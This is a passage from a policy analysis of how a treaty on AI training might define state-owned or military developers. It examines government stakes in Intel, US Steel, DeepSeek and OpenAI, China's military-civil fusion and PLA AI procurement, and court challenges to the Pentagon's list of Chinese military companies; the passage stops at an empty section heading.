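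Subsidy investigators also have a way to deal with secrecy that would not work as well for AI. Under the USMCA, published by Global Affairs Canada as the *Canada-United States-Mexico Agreement (CUSMA)*, a government in a dispute about state-owned enterprises has 30 days to answer the other side's written questions, and the panel should draw adverse inferences if it does not cooperate. The natural inference in a subsidy case is that the company belongs to the state, which hurts the government that withheld the information, but under an exemption for state developers the same inference would help that government. This is another reason to put the burden of proof on the government that claims the exemption. A defence ministry with a secret training programme would then have to disclose it or lose the exemption, even though it may have wanted the exemption mainly to keep the programme secret.

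## State shares, golden shares and party committees in AI companies

Governments usually own much less of an AI company than the 30% in the hypothetical example, and the rights attached to their shares vary widely. An ordinary share carries a claim on profits and usually a vote at shareholder meetings. A board seat gives access to information and one vote among several on spending and management. A veto only lets its holder block decisions.

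Companies can grant ownership, voting and veto rights separately, so a government can own shares that it cannot vote freely, or hold a veto while owning almost no shares. In China, a Communist Party committee can also influence a company from inside without owning any shares.

### Intel and US Steel

The US government's stakes in US Steel and the chipmaker Intel are the most likely models for a stake in an AI developer. In August 2025, the government acquired about 10% of Intel for $8.9 billion. Intel announced that the government would have no board seat and would vote with Intel's board on most matters. The government also received an option to buy another 5% if Intel gives up majority ownership of its manufacturing business.

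The government is therefore Intel's largest shareholder but has less formal say than an ordinary investor of that size. It still has informal influence. In the Council on Foreign Relations podcast *Why Washington Is Considering a Stake in OpenAI*, Patterson and Mallaby discuss a newspaper account of Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick urging other technology companies to buy from Intel. A company that benefits from such help has a reason to cooperate with the government, even though the help itself isn't influence over the company.

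In July 2026, Axios' *OpenAI courts Trump administration as its latest investor* reported that the government held 9.9% of Intel, whose shares had risen nearly 400% since the purchase. Patterson and Mallaby describe a lawsuit brought on the grounds that only Congress can authorise the government to own part of a listed company. They also mention a House bill that would retroactively give such stakes a legal framework.

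The US Steel arrangement gives the US government a veto with almost no ownership. In 2025, the Japanese company Nippon Steel won US approval to buy US Steel partly by giving the government a golden share. The share lets the government veto plant shutdowns and certain other decisions, while Nippon Steel owns the ordinary shares (Deutscher, 2026, *OpenAI could reportedly give 5% stake to US government*). In September 2025, US Steel dropped a plan to stop processing steel at a plant in Illinois, reportedly after Lutnick threatened to use the veto. A similar share in an AI developer could let the government veto the sale of a data centre or the release of a model. Deutscher says it is unclear whether officials will ask AI companies for one.

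### The 1% shares in Chinese internet companies

A special management share is a small Chinese state holding in a company, usually 1%, that carries rights an ordinary investor with the same stake could not expect. The best-known example is in ByteDance, which created TikTok and also trains large AI models. In April 2021, a company owned by three state bodies bought 1% of a ByteDance subsidiary in Beijing. The subsidiary holds licences for Douyin, the Chinese counterpart of TikTok, and the news app Toutiao. The buyer also gained one of the subsidiary's three board seats. State investors later took similar stakes in subsidiaries of Alibaba and Tencent.

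ByteDance says it needs the state's 1% stake and board seat for its Chinese news licences, and that the arrangement does not affect its operations abroad. The stake gives the state no shares in ByteDance's parent company, which is registered in the Cayman Islands, and the other two directors can outvote the state's appointee. But the appointee can see what the board is planning, and a company that depends on government licences has good reason to avoid a confrontation with the state.

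ByteDance could also train its models in a different subsidiary. A treaty rule based only on who owns shares in the named developer might then miss the state's stake.

### Party committees

The Communist Party's constitution requires a party organisation in any workplace with at least three party members, and China's Company Law requires companies to provide the conditions for its activities. Both rules apply to private companies, so a party committee alone is weak evidence of state control.

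A party committee's formal powers depend on whether the company is state-owned or private. In a state-owned company, the party's constitution gives the committee a leading role in deciding major matters. In a private company, the committee is supposed to guide the business in obeying the law, lead the trade union and youth league, and promote the company's healthy development, but these rules do not give it a vote on what the company trains.

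Lauren Yu-Hsin Lin and Curtis Milhaupt's *Party Building or Noisy Signaling?* (2021) examined the charters of listed Chinese companies from 2015 to 2018. Most of the state-owned companies had written a role for the party into their charters, but only a small minority of the private ones had. The strength of the provisions also differed among the companies that adopted them. A charter provision is only indirect evidence of the party's influence, since a party committee can have influence without one and a company may adopt the wording just to please officials. If a founder is also the party secretary, outsiders can hardly tell whether the committee directs the management or the management directs the committee.

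The US Department of Commerce listed party committees as a sign of state control. A committee is stronger evidence if an investigator can show that it changed a particular decision, but the records needed to do so are usually internal.

### DeepSeek's first outside investors

DeepSeek, an AI developer in Hangzhou, is a useful test case because it has sold shares to the state while its founder, Liang Wenfeng, has kept control. Before any outsider invested, Liang held an 84.29% beneficial share and all the votes, according to 世界新聞網's *DeepSeek增資 創辦人梁文鋒持股從1％飆至34％*, a report on a registry change in April 2026.

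In June 2026, DeepSeek reportedly raised just over 50 billion yuan, about 20 billion of it from its founder, Liang Wenfeng. Reuters, citing the US technology publication The Information, reported the terms but could not immediately verify them. Under the reported terms, investors put their money in a limited partnership that Liang manages rather than directly in DeepSeek. They received no votes and could not sell for five years. The only exception was the state-backed National Artificial Intelligence Industry Investment Fund, set up in 2025, which invested directly, received votes and was exempt from the five-year restriction.

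The Wall Street Journal's sources described the same structure, according to 聯合新聞網's *DeepSeek完成首輪融資 估值在中國AI新創企業中最高*. Bloomberg also reported that the national fund received voting rights while Tencent and the retailer JD did not, according to a headline in Techmeme's *Sources*. All three accounts rely on unnamed people, possibly the same ones.

On 14 July, DeepSeek registered two new shareholders in China's company registry, according to 证券时报's *DeepSeek完成首轮融资 多家A股公司间接参股* (2026). The partnership Hangzhou Chengli holds 8.52%, and the national fund holds 0.28%. These entries support the claim that the fund invested directly, but they do not confirm the voting terms or the restriction on sales.

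A stock-exchange filing provides a way to check the fund's percentage. As AsiaOne's *Chinese filing implies DeepSeek valuation of around $67b* explains, a Chinese luggage maker disclosed that an investment fund it had joined paid 2.9 billion yuan for an indirect 0.8265% of DeepSeek. The calculation is:

- Implied value of DeepSeek: 2.9 billion ÷ 0.008265 = about 351 billion yuan.
- National fund's share, if it paid the reported 980 million yuan: 0.98 ÷ 351 = about 0.28%.

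The result matches the registry. A source quoted in *How DeepSeek's landmark funding cements founder's grip amid heated AI rivalry* (Jiang, 2026) valued DeepSeek at about 400 billion yuan, which would give the fund a stake of about 0.25%. By either figure, the fund supplied about 2% of the money in the round and received about 0.3% of the company.

Such a small share of the votes cannot decide anything by itself. But the state fund received terms that Tencent did not, even though Tencent reportedly invested ten times as much. This could show that the state has special influence over DeepSeek, or the fund may simply have had a rule against investing through such a structure. *DeepSeek，千亿融资落地* (杨, 2026) reports that a rule of this kind kept another state investor out of the next round. None of these accounts mentions a board seat or veto for the fund, although a private shareholders' agreement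 could contain either.

### More state money in the second round

DeepSeek's second round, in October 2026, brought in much more state money. 智东西's *刚刚，梁文锋千亿融资细节曝光* (2026), citing The Information's *Behind DeepSeek's $16 Billion Funding*, puts the total at 105.5 billion yuan and the share from state-owned investors at 27%, compared with 2% in the first round. Reuters' *DeepSeek wrapping up $15 billion fundraising to fuel AI race*, citing its own sources, had already reported a total of about 100 billion yuan and described many of the investors as state-backed, but it did not give the 27% figure.

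The registry allows a rough check of The Information's 27%. In November, it showed 31 new partners in a second partnership, Hangzhou Chengyan, and 杨 lists their shares. China Mobile and the brokerage CITIC Securities each have 7.65%, a fund linked to the insurer China Life has 4.78%, and China Telecom has 2.87%. Smaller entries linked to the investment bank CICC and the chipmaker SMIC bring the total to about 26%. The national fund reportedly invested another 1 billion yuan, or about 1% of the round. If it did so outside the partnership, the total is close to 27%.

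But even this figure depends on who counts as the state. CITIC Securities is a listed company in which the state-owned CITIC group owns well under half of the shares. A test based on majority ownership might therefore classify it as private, which would reduce the state's share of the round by more than a quarter.

The state's part of the round is also much larger than its share of DeepSeek. At the reported valuation of 615.5 billion yuan after the investment, the calculation is:

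- State money in the second round: 27% of 105.5 billion = about 28.5 billion yuan.
- Share of DeepSeek bought with it: 28.5 ÷ 615.5 = about 4.6%.
- National fund's first stake, after the new shares diluted it: about 0.2%.

State investors therefore have a financial interest of nearly 5% in DeepSeek but very few votes. The second-round investors in the partnership have no votes, according to *DeepSeek第二轮融资落地！31家出资方都是谁？* (郑, 2026). The partnership owns 17.265% of DeepSeek, and Liang owns 99% of the company that manages the partnership.

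IT之家's *DeepSeek 新一轮千亿级融资落地，梁文锋保留绝对控制权* reports that Liang still holds about 67.42% of DeepSeek, directly and indirectly. It also gives DeepSeek's registered capital before and after the round. The increase exceeds the new partnership's share by about 0.16% of the company, worth about 1 billion yuan. A second direct purchase by the national fund could explain the difference, although nobody has confirmed one. The fund would then hold about 0.4% of DeepSeek directly.

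The negotiations also suggest that Liang was in charge. 杨 reports that DeepSeek screened prospective investors and gave them little information. Some asked for better terms and were told there was no room to negotiate. A state that wanted formal control would probably have bargained harder, though it could still rely on regulation or private pressure.

*DeepSeek千亿融资落地？* (刘, 2026) notes that DeepSeek had not commented on the amounts, and reports market talk that the company would file for a stock-market listing by the end of 2026. A prospectus could settle some of the questions about votes. The percentages above may already be out of date, because the registry recorded another change of investors and a new filing of the company's articles of association on 24 November, according to IT之家's *DeepSeek 关联公司新增增值电信业务*.

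### A 5% or 50% stake in OpenAI

The US government could end up with a similar share of OpenAI. In July 2026, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had discussed giving the government 5% of the company. The stake would have been worth $42.6 billion at OpenAI's March valuation of $852 billion (Ziady, 2026, *OpenAI in talks to give Trump administration a 5% stake*). OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, argued that the stake would give the public a share of the profits from AI. The plan would place the shares in a fund like Alaska's Permanent Fund, which invests the state's oil wealth.

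*OpenAI proposes 5% stake for US government amid Washington pressure* (Avcioglu, 2026) reports that other leading US developers would give up stakes of the same size under the proposal, but that it was unclear whether they would agree. In July, Axios described the talks as very preliminary and said a deal would probably need an act of Congress. None of these accounts specifies voting rights. If the government accepted the same terms as in its Intel deal, it would have a large financial interest but little formal control. A golden share like the one in US Steel could give it a say over particular decisions.

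The US government can already influence OpenAI without owning any of it. A source told CNN that the White House had asked OpenAI to limit the release of its GPT-5.6 model to a few approved partners (Ziady). Axios points out that a stake in OpenAI would give the government a financial interest when deciding whether to restrict releases.

Senator Bernie Sanders wants a much larger public stake. On 2 June 2026, he announced the American AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Act, which would impose a one-time 50% tax on the stock of the largest AI companies. They would pay it in shares, and the fund would have votes and board seats, according to *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie* (Lichtenberg, 2026). *AI*, from the free-market think tank American Action Forum, quotes Sanders as wanting the government to "block decisions that hurt our citizens".

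President Trump also favoured public stakes, but he spoke of partnerships rather than a compulsory transfer. His former AI adviser David Sacks attacked the bill as a step towards fusing companies with the government. The American Action Forum called the bill "forthcoming" in June, and Patterson and Mallaby were still discussing it as a proposal that summer.

### How the tests classify DeepSeek and OpenAI

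The table applies the CPTPP's percentage test and the WTO's authority test to DeepSeek and to three possible versions of OpenAI.

| Company | Percentage test (CPTPP) | Authority test (WTO) |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek, with nearly 5% state money and under 1% state votes | Private | Probably private, but open to dispute |
| OpenAI, with a 5% state stake on Intel's terms | Private | Very probably private |
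| OpenAI, with a 5% state stake and a veto like US Steel's | Private | Open to dispute |
| OpenAI, after a 50% levy with votes | Private at exactly 50%, unless the state can appoint most of the board | Open to dispute, with a stronger case for a public body |

DeepSeek is far below every threshold in the percentage test, even if an inspector counts all of the state's money and ignores the missing voting rights. The authority test depends more on evidence outside the share register. An investigator following Commerce's approach could point to the national fund's special terms, the growth in state investment, any government plan for the AI industry and any party committee. But Liang kept control in both rounds. On the public evidence, his argument seems stronger, though a secret instruction from officials could change the answer even if shareholdings stayed the same.

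The same method would be awkward for Washington, because China could cite the request to restrict GPT-5.6 as evidence that the US government controls OpenAI, and a 5% stake would strengthen its case. The United States could reasonably reply that regulating a company does not give it governmental authority, but China could say the same when American investigators cite Chinese regulation. Two companies with about 5% state money could therefore be classified differently, mainly because investigators viewed the two countries' political systems differently.

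Under the Sanders bill, OpenAI could remain private for the purposes of the CPTPP, because a government stake of exactly 50% is not "more than 50%" of the shares or votes. One additional share would make it state-owned. The USMCA's definition is broader, and OpenAI would probably count as state-owned under it at 50%. Under the authority test, the case for calling OpenAI a public body would be stronger if a fund used its votes to protect the public, but that would not settle the question.

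If a treaty exempted state-owned developers, a levy of just over 50% of company shares could exempt every leading US company at once. Altman's 5% plan would also give the government a stake in every company that agreed to it, but that stake would be too small to make them state-owned under the CPTPP's definition.

DeepSeek would have remained private under the percentage test throughout 2026, even though state investment grew. But inspectors would have had to recheck its ownership after the registry changes in April, July and November, and they would have needed the private agreements that determine who can vote.

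## China's military-civil fusion: policy and procurement evidence

A government can involve a company in its work without buying its shares. China's main policy for bringing private companies into defence is military-civil fusion, which aims to join civilian and military research, industry and procurement. If a treaty exempted military developers, its drafters would have to decide which participating companies count as military.

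### How the policy developed

In 1978, Deng Xiaoping encouraged China's state-owned arms manufacturers to make civilian goods too (McFaul, Bresnick and Chou, 2025, *Pulling Back the Curtain on China’s Military-Civil Fusion*). Military-civil fusion, which President Hu Jintao introduced in 2007, grew out of that policy. Hu's successor, Xi Jinping, has used fusion to bring civilian technology into the armed forces and to open defence contracts to more competition.

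Xi seems to have raised fusion to a national strategy in 2015, according to *The Staged Death of China's Military-Civil Fusion*, a 2026 article in The Diplomat. The 2016 five-year plan had a subsection on fusion, with the sea, space and cyberspace as priorities. In 2017, the Communist Party set up a Central Military-Civil Fusion Development Commission with Xi as its first director. The provinces then created their own commissions, with offices to do the daily work.

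American officials soon began to cite military-civil fusion (MCF) as a reason to restrict visas and investment, and Chinese leaders largely stopped mentioning it. Xi apparently last used the term in public in 2019, and it does not appear in the outlines of the 2021 and 2026 five-year plans. But the party kept fusion in its charter when it revised the text in 2022, and Shandong province's fusion commission was still operating in 2025. In 2016, a marine laboratory in Qingdao and the navy's submarine academy opened a "Joint Laboratory for Maritime MCF". The joint laboratory has since dropped "MCF" from its name, but it still uses civilian staff and resources for naval projects.

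The Diplomat article concludes that the government hid the policy instead of ending it. The fact that the offices still exist supports that conclusion, although it doesn't show how much they achieve. McFaul and colleagues are unsure why the term faded, but they also think the government's aims have stayed the same. Either way, a treaty could not identify military developers by the fusion label, because an organisation can drop the label without changing its work.

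### The tools

Open procurement is the most visible tool of military-civil fusion. China's military, the People's Liberation Army (PLA), publishes many of its procurement requests so that companies outside the traditional arms industry can bid. Grevatt's *China launches 'deregulation trial' for private sector defence contractors* describes a further reform meant to bring private companies into developing and producing military equipment.

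The government also offers subsidies and tax incentives to civilian companies that adapt their products for military use, according to The Decoder's *Thousands of procurement documents show how China's army wants to weaponize AI*. A state investment fund supports companies whose technology has both civilian and military uses. The Wire China (2024) found that listed companies had begun to obscure this fund's name, so even a shareholder list may not clearly show the connection.

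Universities and shared sites help move technology between the civilian and military sectors. In 2017, China's cabinet, the State Council, told universities and research institutes to do more defence research and weapons development. By then, more than 150 universities had credentials for classified weapons research, according to an article in War on the Rocks, a defence publication. Beijing's Zhongguancun technology district has a military-civil fusion industrial park, and one company there sells AI-based combat simulations to several branches of the PLA.

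### Who wins the PLA's AI contracts

McFaul and colleagues at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) tried to find out who supplies the PLA. They collected 2,857 AI-related award notices from 2023 and 2024 using keyword searches and a language model, and a person decided the cases where the two disagreed. They defined "AI-related" broadly to include language models, drones, virtual reality, data collection and hardware that might run AI.

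The notices named 1,560 winning organisations. The researchers credited subsidiaries' contracts to their parent organisations, then studied the 338 organisations that had won at least two contracts and sorted them into three groups.

| Group | Organisations | Total published value | Average published value |
|---|---|---|---|
| State-owned enterprises | 40 | $242.9 million | $747,340 |
| Research institutions | 55 | $43.4 million | $161,438 |
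| Nontraditional vendors | 243 | $100.8 million | $170,048 |

Nontraditional vendors made up nearly three-quarters of the organisations and won 764 contracts, more than either of the other groups. But they received about 26% of the published value, while state-owned enterprises received about 63%. The state-owned China Electronics Technology Group won 90 contracts. Eleven of the top fifteen suppliers were state-owned enterprises or research institutions with defence ties.

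These figures show many small private suppliers around a much richer state-owned core. They may also understate how many companies want the work, since 3,789 organisations appeared as bidders and each notice listed at most three.

### A category that depends on what companies report

A "nontraditional vendor" in this study is a company that does not report state ownership. The researchers relied mainly on companies' own websites, supplemented by business registration records. They did not try to prove who owned each company, and they expected many of these vendors to have indirect, informal or hidden ties to the state. Their finding that nearly three-quarters of the suppliers were nontraditional therefore doesn't show that nearly three-quarters were private.

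A vendor classified as nontraditional can still have ties to a company linked to the state. iFlytek Digital, the largest nontraditional vendor, won 20 contracts, including one for a speech processing and translation system. It was a subsidiary of the speech-recognition company iFlytek until 2021, when iFlytek reportedly sold its shares. The ultimate beneficiaries of the new ownership group were iFlytek executives. iFlytek has links to the Chinese Academy of Sciences, a state research body, but the researchers classified iFlytek Digital as nontraditional because it does not report any such affiliation.

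Sichuan Tengden, a drone maker, received large investments from two regional governments. Its founder had helped design fighter aircraft at a state-owned institute. Tengden sold the PLA's Rocket Force a medium-sized combat drone, one of the first known cases of a company outside the state sector supplying a complete military system. Tengden also counts as a nontraditional vendor in the study. A treaty inspector might well call it a state developer based on its funding, but would need to know how large the governments' stakes were to apply a majority-ownership test.

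The categories still suit the researchers' purpose, which was to see whether the PLA was buying from new kinds of suppliers. But they would work badly as a legal test, because a company could change its classification by editing its website.

### What open notices miss

The data exclude classified contracts, and winning a public contract can lead to further work that the PLA offers only by invitation. The study also lacks a set of notices from early 2023. The 2,090 notices with a published value total $535.5 million over two years, compared with military spending of several hundred billion dollars a year. The study therefore can't show what share of the PLA's AI comes from private companies.

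Published notices can also be incomplete. The Wire China's *Nvidia’s China Partners and the PLA* (2026), which draws on similar records, notes that an award identifies the winning bidder but does not prove delivery. Some official records conceal the buyer's name, which usually means the buyer is sensitive. An inspector could then see that a company had sold servers without learning that the customer was military.

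The evidence may not last either. A second CSET study, *China's Military AI Wish List* (Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul, 2026), left out references to individual documents, partly because the documents were no longer online. A government that wanted to dispute a company's classification a few years later might find the public record gone.

### What the PLA asks companies to build

Probasco and colleagues examined more than 9,000 requests for proposals from the same two years, concentrating on command, intelligence, cyber operations and targeting. The requests show what the PLA wants but, unlike awards, do not show who won the work.

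Many of the requests are for software that combines data from different sensors to find ships, submarines or satellites. One is for a system to control more than 80 aircraft at once over distances of more than 200 miles. Another is for a library of video, audio and images in at least ten languages for producing deepfakes (realistic fabrications of people's faces or voices). Other requests have obvious civilian counterparts, such as predicting tides and fog, or using a language model to spot early signs of an infectious disease outbreak. An exemption based on military ownership would cover all of these, but one based on military use might not.

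The PLA often wants the work done within three to six months and offers a fairly small budget. Probasco and colleagues infer that the PLA is trying out many prototypes and expects some to fail. They found no requests for major weapons systems, and they could not tell which projects had produced anything the PLA adopted.

Many requests require bidders to have operated for at least three years, which excludes new companies. Some requests call for models from DeepSeek, which was founded only in 2023. Contractors can still supply these models because not every request includes the three-year rule, and an established contractor can install a model that another company trained.

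### How far the policy reaches

Some American officials have treated every Chinese technology company as a potential part of the military. Vice President Mike Pence said in 2019 that companies in China had to share their technology with the armed forces "by law and presidential fiat". Secretary of State Mike Pompeo made a similar claim in 2020 and said the duty also applied to researchers. If they were right, any Chinese developer could become a military developer whenever the government wished.

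The CSET data gives this view some support. Hundreds of companies with no declared state ownership supply the PLA, and so do civilian universities such as Tsinghua. Kania (2023) told a US congressional commission that some start-ups had made military-civil fusion a core part of their business. The Pentagon added two much larger companies, Alibaba and Baidu, to its list of Chinese military companies in June 2026, according to Daily Sabah's *Soldiers without uniforms*.

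However, this evidence mostly shows companies competing for work, not a duty to hand over technology. McFaul and colleagues list the attractions of a military contract, including higher margins than civilian sales, subsidies and a better reputation. If the PLA could easily take whatever it wanted, it would have less reason to advertise, pay and offer incentives. The tenders therefore weaken the claim that fusion already works by compulsion. They do not show that a company could refuse an order, because the government may still have powers of compulsion that it seldom uses.

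Others see fusion as an ambition that China has only partly achieved. The Washington think tank CNAS (2021) found that years of reform had done little to lower the barriers to defence work. Only a small proportion of private companies had taken part, and those with relevant technology complained of red tape much as American companies do. Lee (2025), in *The Role of Military-Civil Fusion in PLA Strategy*, credits the policy with speeding up the PLA's modernisation but describes bureaucratic delays and poor coordination of research.

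Secrecy is another barrier, because companies can't bid for work they aren't allowed to know about. Corruption and reluctance are harder to measure because award notices do not record bribes or identify companies that chose not to bid. The listed companies that obscured their state investor's name may have been worried about foreign sanctions, but they still accepted the investment.

The newer data suggests that participation has grown since the CNAS assessment. The number of AI-related contracts awarded between May and December rose from 1,039 in 2023 to 1,249 in 2024. In the CSET sample, nontraditional vendors won 61% of the contracts they bid for, compared with 63% for state-owned enterprises, although missing data on losing bids makes this comparison uncertain. McFaul and colleagues do not claim that the policy caused the change. China's private technology sector was growing quickly anyway,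 and the PLA may have bought from it because it had better products.

The sceptical account therefore seems out of date on how many suppliers there are, but still right that their role is limited. State-owned enterprises get the most valuable contracts and are still protected from competition for major weapons. The broad American claim is right that private ownership does not keep a company out of military work, but the procurement evidence does not support treating all Chinese companies as military developers.

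### Supplying the PLA and training frontier models for it

A company can sell AI to the military without training a frontier model. The company may build a drone, label images or connect an existing model to a command system, none of which requires the large pre-training run that a treaty would probably limit.

The contracts are probably too small for many of them to pay for such training runs. The average published award in the whole CSET dataset was about $256,000, far too little for one. A deadline of three to six months also fits adapting a finished model better than developing a new one. A classified contract could be much larger, but it would not be in the data.

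There is better evidence that the PLA uses models companies have already trained. Besides the requests for DeepSeek's models, a November 2026 report by two US House committees cites procurement records for servers able to run DeepSeek and Alibaba's Qwen in a command system. According to *China's Military Uses AI for Cyber Drills, US Report Raises Concerns* (2026), a rewritten news agency story about the report, the PLA has also explored using models from Moonshot AI and MiniMax on isolated networks.

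This does not show that the developers worked with the PLA, because DeepSeek and Alibaba have released the weights of many of their models, which anyone with suitable computers can download and run. The committees' report contains a more direct sign of contact with another developer, Zhipu. People linked to a military cyber intelligence unit visited Zhipu's Beijing headquarters several times, most recently in August. Their discussions are not public and could have been about anything from buying a finished product to commissioning a new one.

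Reuters reviewed more than 80 Chinese academic papers and patents and found that military researchers had used the outputs of OpenAI and Anthropic models to train Chinese systems for defence (AsiaOne, *Chinese military researchers tap US AI models to train defence systems*, 2026). Training on a stronger model's outputs is usually a cheap way to give a smaller model some of the stronger one's abilities, so this finding is weak evidence of training at the frontier.

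Neither CSET study reports a contract to pre-train a frontier model for the PLA. Secret programmes may exist, and these studies were not designed to find them. Public evidence suggests that private companies are the main source of China's leading models. RAND's *Full Stack* (2025) attributes most of the growth in Chinese AI to innovation at private technology companies, with help from the state.

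### Whom an exemption for military developers would cover

The scope of an exemption for "military developers" would depend heavily on which ties to the military count. If the treaty counted any organisation that had sold AI to the armed forces, all 1,560 Chinese contract winners in the CSET data might qualify, including drone makers and universities that will never approach a cap on training. DeepSeek's status would be unclear, because the public requests for its models do not show that DeepSeek itself sold anything to the PLA.

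The drafters could instead define a military developer as any developer whose models the military uses. That would cover DeepSeek and Alibaba, but it would be far too broad. OpenAI and Anthropic might also qualify as Chinese military developers, because researchers in China have used their models' outputs.

A narrower clause could cover only models that a developer trains to a military order. This would come closest to covering what a defence ministry would want to protect, and it would leave out most small suppliers. But the most important orders are probably secret, as with state instructions in the law of attribution, and each training run would need a separate decision.

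Existing lists of military organisations have gaps, although an agreed list would be simpler to apply. The Australian Strategic Policy Institute keeps a tracker that rates Chinese universities by their defence ties. Of the 51 universities that won at least two contracts in the CSET data, the institute rated 14 as medium or low risk and omitted eight. East China Normal University, rated low risk, had won five contracts, including one for software to help unmanned vehicles navigate.

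Small suppliers could matter even if they never train a large model of their own. If one military contract were enough for an exemption, a leading developer could relabel its next training run as a small supplier's work. China could also quote Pence, Pompeo and the Commerce Department's memorandum to claim the exemption for all its companies.

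## The US list of Chinese military companies as a test of classification

The US Department of Defense already keeps a list similar to the register of military developers that an owner-based exemption would need. Section 1260H of the 2021 defence authorisation act requires it to publish a yearly list of "Chinese military companies" that operate in the United States. Several companies have challenged their listings in court, and the rulings show what evidence the Pentagon uses and how well that evidence withstands judicial review.

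A listing is not a formal sanction, but Congress has attached penalties to it. Since 30 June 2026, the law has barred the Pentagon from signing contracts with listed companies, and from 2027 it also bars the Pentagon from buying their products through third parties, according to Ynet's *Pentagon targets Alibaba, Baidu and BYD over alleged China military ties*.

### What makes a company military

A 1998 law told the Pentagon to identify "Communist Chinese military companies", such as those the PLA owned or controlled. Congress has broadened the definition several times since, as the US District Court for the District of Columbia recounts in *WuXi AppTec Co., Ltd. v. U.S. Department of Defense* (2026). A company now qualifies if it does commercial business and either has certain ties to the Chinese state or is a "military-civil fusion contributor".

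A company has these ties if the PLA or another named state body owns or controls it, or if it acts on that body's behalf. Since December 2024, it has also been enough for the company to be "affiliated with" such a body, which Congress defined as being "in close formal or informal association". Congress also added bodies outside the armed forces, including the police, the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology, and the commission that supervises state-owned enterprises. The definition can therefore cover a state-owned company that does no military work.

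The 2021 version gave eight ways to become a military-civil fusion contributor, which the US District Court for the District of Columbia's *Hesai Technology Co., Ltd v. U.S. Department of Defense* (2025) sets out in full. A company qualifies if it does any of the following:

- It knowingly receives state or party assistance through science and technology programmes that China's military planners began.
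- It has an affiliation with the industry ministry, which can include a research project.
- It receives assistance, direction or policy guidance from the agency for defence science and industry.
- It meets the Chinese cabinet's definition of a "defense enterprise".
- It has premises in a military-civil fusion enterprise zone, an affiliation with one, or state assistance through one.
- It holds a Chinese military production licence.
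- It advertises on a Chinese platform for military procurement.
- It belongs to any other group that the US Secretary of Defense considers appropriate.

In 2024, Congress extended this list too, for example to companies that the Chinese government has named a "Single Champion".

The Hesai ruling required the Pentagon to show both that a company meets one of these criteria and that it contributes to China's defence industrial base. An appeals court later left open whether the Pentagon must show that contribution. The 2024 amendments make the question less important, because the Pentagon can now list a company for its association with the industry ministry without calling it a fusion contributor.

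### Evidence the courts accepted and rejected

In March 2021, the smartphone maker Xiaomi won the first important case under the 1998 law. The Pentagon had based the listing mainly on a state award to Xiaomi's founder and the company's investment plans for 5G and AI. The judge found this evidence too weak and barred the Pentagon from enforcing the listing. The Pentagon removed Xiaomi from the list two months later.

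Hesai, which makes laser sensors for cars, was less successful. The Pentagon listed it in January 2024 because of its affiliation with the industry ministry. Hesai sued, and before the court ruled, the Pentagon removed the company and immediately relisted it on four grounds. The judge needed only one to uphold the listing, which was that Hesai had built or planned development centres in two industrial zones, in Chongqing and Jiading, where local authorities promote military-civil fusion. Hesai objected that Amazon Web Services, Volvo and Qualcomm would qualify on the same basis. The judge replied that, under the law, residence in such a zone is enough to meet this criterion. On the separate question of whether Hesai contributes to the defence industrial base, he rejected its argument that only companies supplying China's government or military for defence purposes do so.

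In August 2026, the appeals court ruled for Hesai on procedure in *Hesai Technology Co., Ltd v. United States Department of Defense* (Garcia, 2026). It held that the Pentagon must show a company the unclassified evidence and let it respond before listing it. The Pentagon had argued that advance notice would let companies hide their ties by moving assets into new entities, but it did not explain why notice would lead Hesai, a publicly traded company already on the list, to do this. The court still left the listing in place.

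The drone maker DJI has been on the list since October 2022. As evidence of state assistance, the Pentagon cited DJI's status as a "National Enterprise Technology Center", a title that 1,636 companies held. A news article reported that holders receive tax benefits and cash subsidies of up to 5 million to 15 million yuan. DJI said it had never received assistance through the title.

The trial judge upheld DJI's listing in September 2025. On appeal, Garcia (2026), in *SZ DJI Technology Co., Ltd. v. United States Department of Defense*, agreed that the Pentagon could reasonably infer from the article that DJI was receiving benefits. DJI also asked why the Pentagon had not listed Nokia Bell, Volkswagen and Nissan, which it said had the same title and made products with military applications. The court said the Pentagon did not have to investigate every similar company before listing one. But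 the Pentagon had blacked out its entire explanation of how DJI contributes to the defence industrial base, and the trial judge had relied instead on material from elsewhere in the report. The appeals court therefore sent this point back to him and allowed him to examine the classified version.

WuXi AppTec, which researches and manufactures drugs for other companies, exposed much more obvious mistakes in August 2026. The Pentagon claimed that a state-owned aviation group held 5.32% of WuXi through an investment fund, but 5.32% was the share of the fund's own assets invested in WuXi. By WuXi's calculation, the fund's stake was worth about $200,000, or 0.001% of the company.

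The Pentagon also cited drug studies that WuXi had supposedly conducted with Chinese universities and a military hospital, but its source listed WuXi only as an outside laboratory. According to the same source, the University of Michigan had a more direct role in a similar study, so the judge observed that the Pentagon's logic would make Michigan a Chinese military company. He barred the Pentagon from giving effect to WuXi's listing while the case continues.

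The judges in these cases asked whether a reasonable person could accept the Pentagon's evidence, rather than deciding for themselves whether a company was military. The WuXi ruling describes review in national security matters as "extremely deferential". Under this standard, a development centre in a particular zone or a widely held state title can support a listing, but a misread source cannot. A company's victory does not prove that it has no military ties. The WuXi judge left open whether a tiny shareholding or laboratory work could be enough, because the Pentagon had not considered those questions.

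### Alibaba, Baidu and BYD

On 8 June 2026, the Pentagon added many of China's best-known technology companies to its list of Chinese military companies, including Alibaba and Baidu, which both train large AI models, and the carmaker BYD. Alibaba said it was not a military company or part of any civil-military fusion strategy, and Baidu called the suggestion "entirely baseless", according to Prothom Alo's *US says BYD, Baidu, Alibaba and other tech giants are aiding China's military*. BYD did not immediately comment.

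The Pentagon's notice gave a brief reason for each listing. DLA Piper (2026) points out that no earlier notice had done so, except a version that the Pentagon published and withdrew in February. More specific allegations about Alibaba had come from a White House memo, which the Financial Times reported in November 2025. According to Asia Times, the memo alleged that Alibaba gave the PLA AI services and access to customer data. Alibaba rejected the accusations.

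Alibaba sued on 23 June, arguing that the Pentagon had listed it without substantial evidence and violated its rights to due process and free speech, according to *Alibaba sues Pentagon over China military blacklist* (Dang, 2026), published by a newspaper that Alibaba owns. In October, the company won an injunction against a related rule that had caused all its US lobbyists to drop it. But the judge did not rule on the listing itself, according to The Business Times' *Alibaba wins ruling on lobbying ban tied to US blacklisting*, so Alibaba remained on the list.

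Diplomacy may also affect which companies are listed. The February version omitted the memory chipmakers CXMT and YMTC. The Pentagon withdrew it about an hour after publication, while officials were preparing for President Trump's visit to Beijing. It did not explain the withdrawal, so the reason is uncertain. The June version included both chipmakers.

### How many companies leave the list, and how quickly

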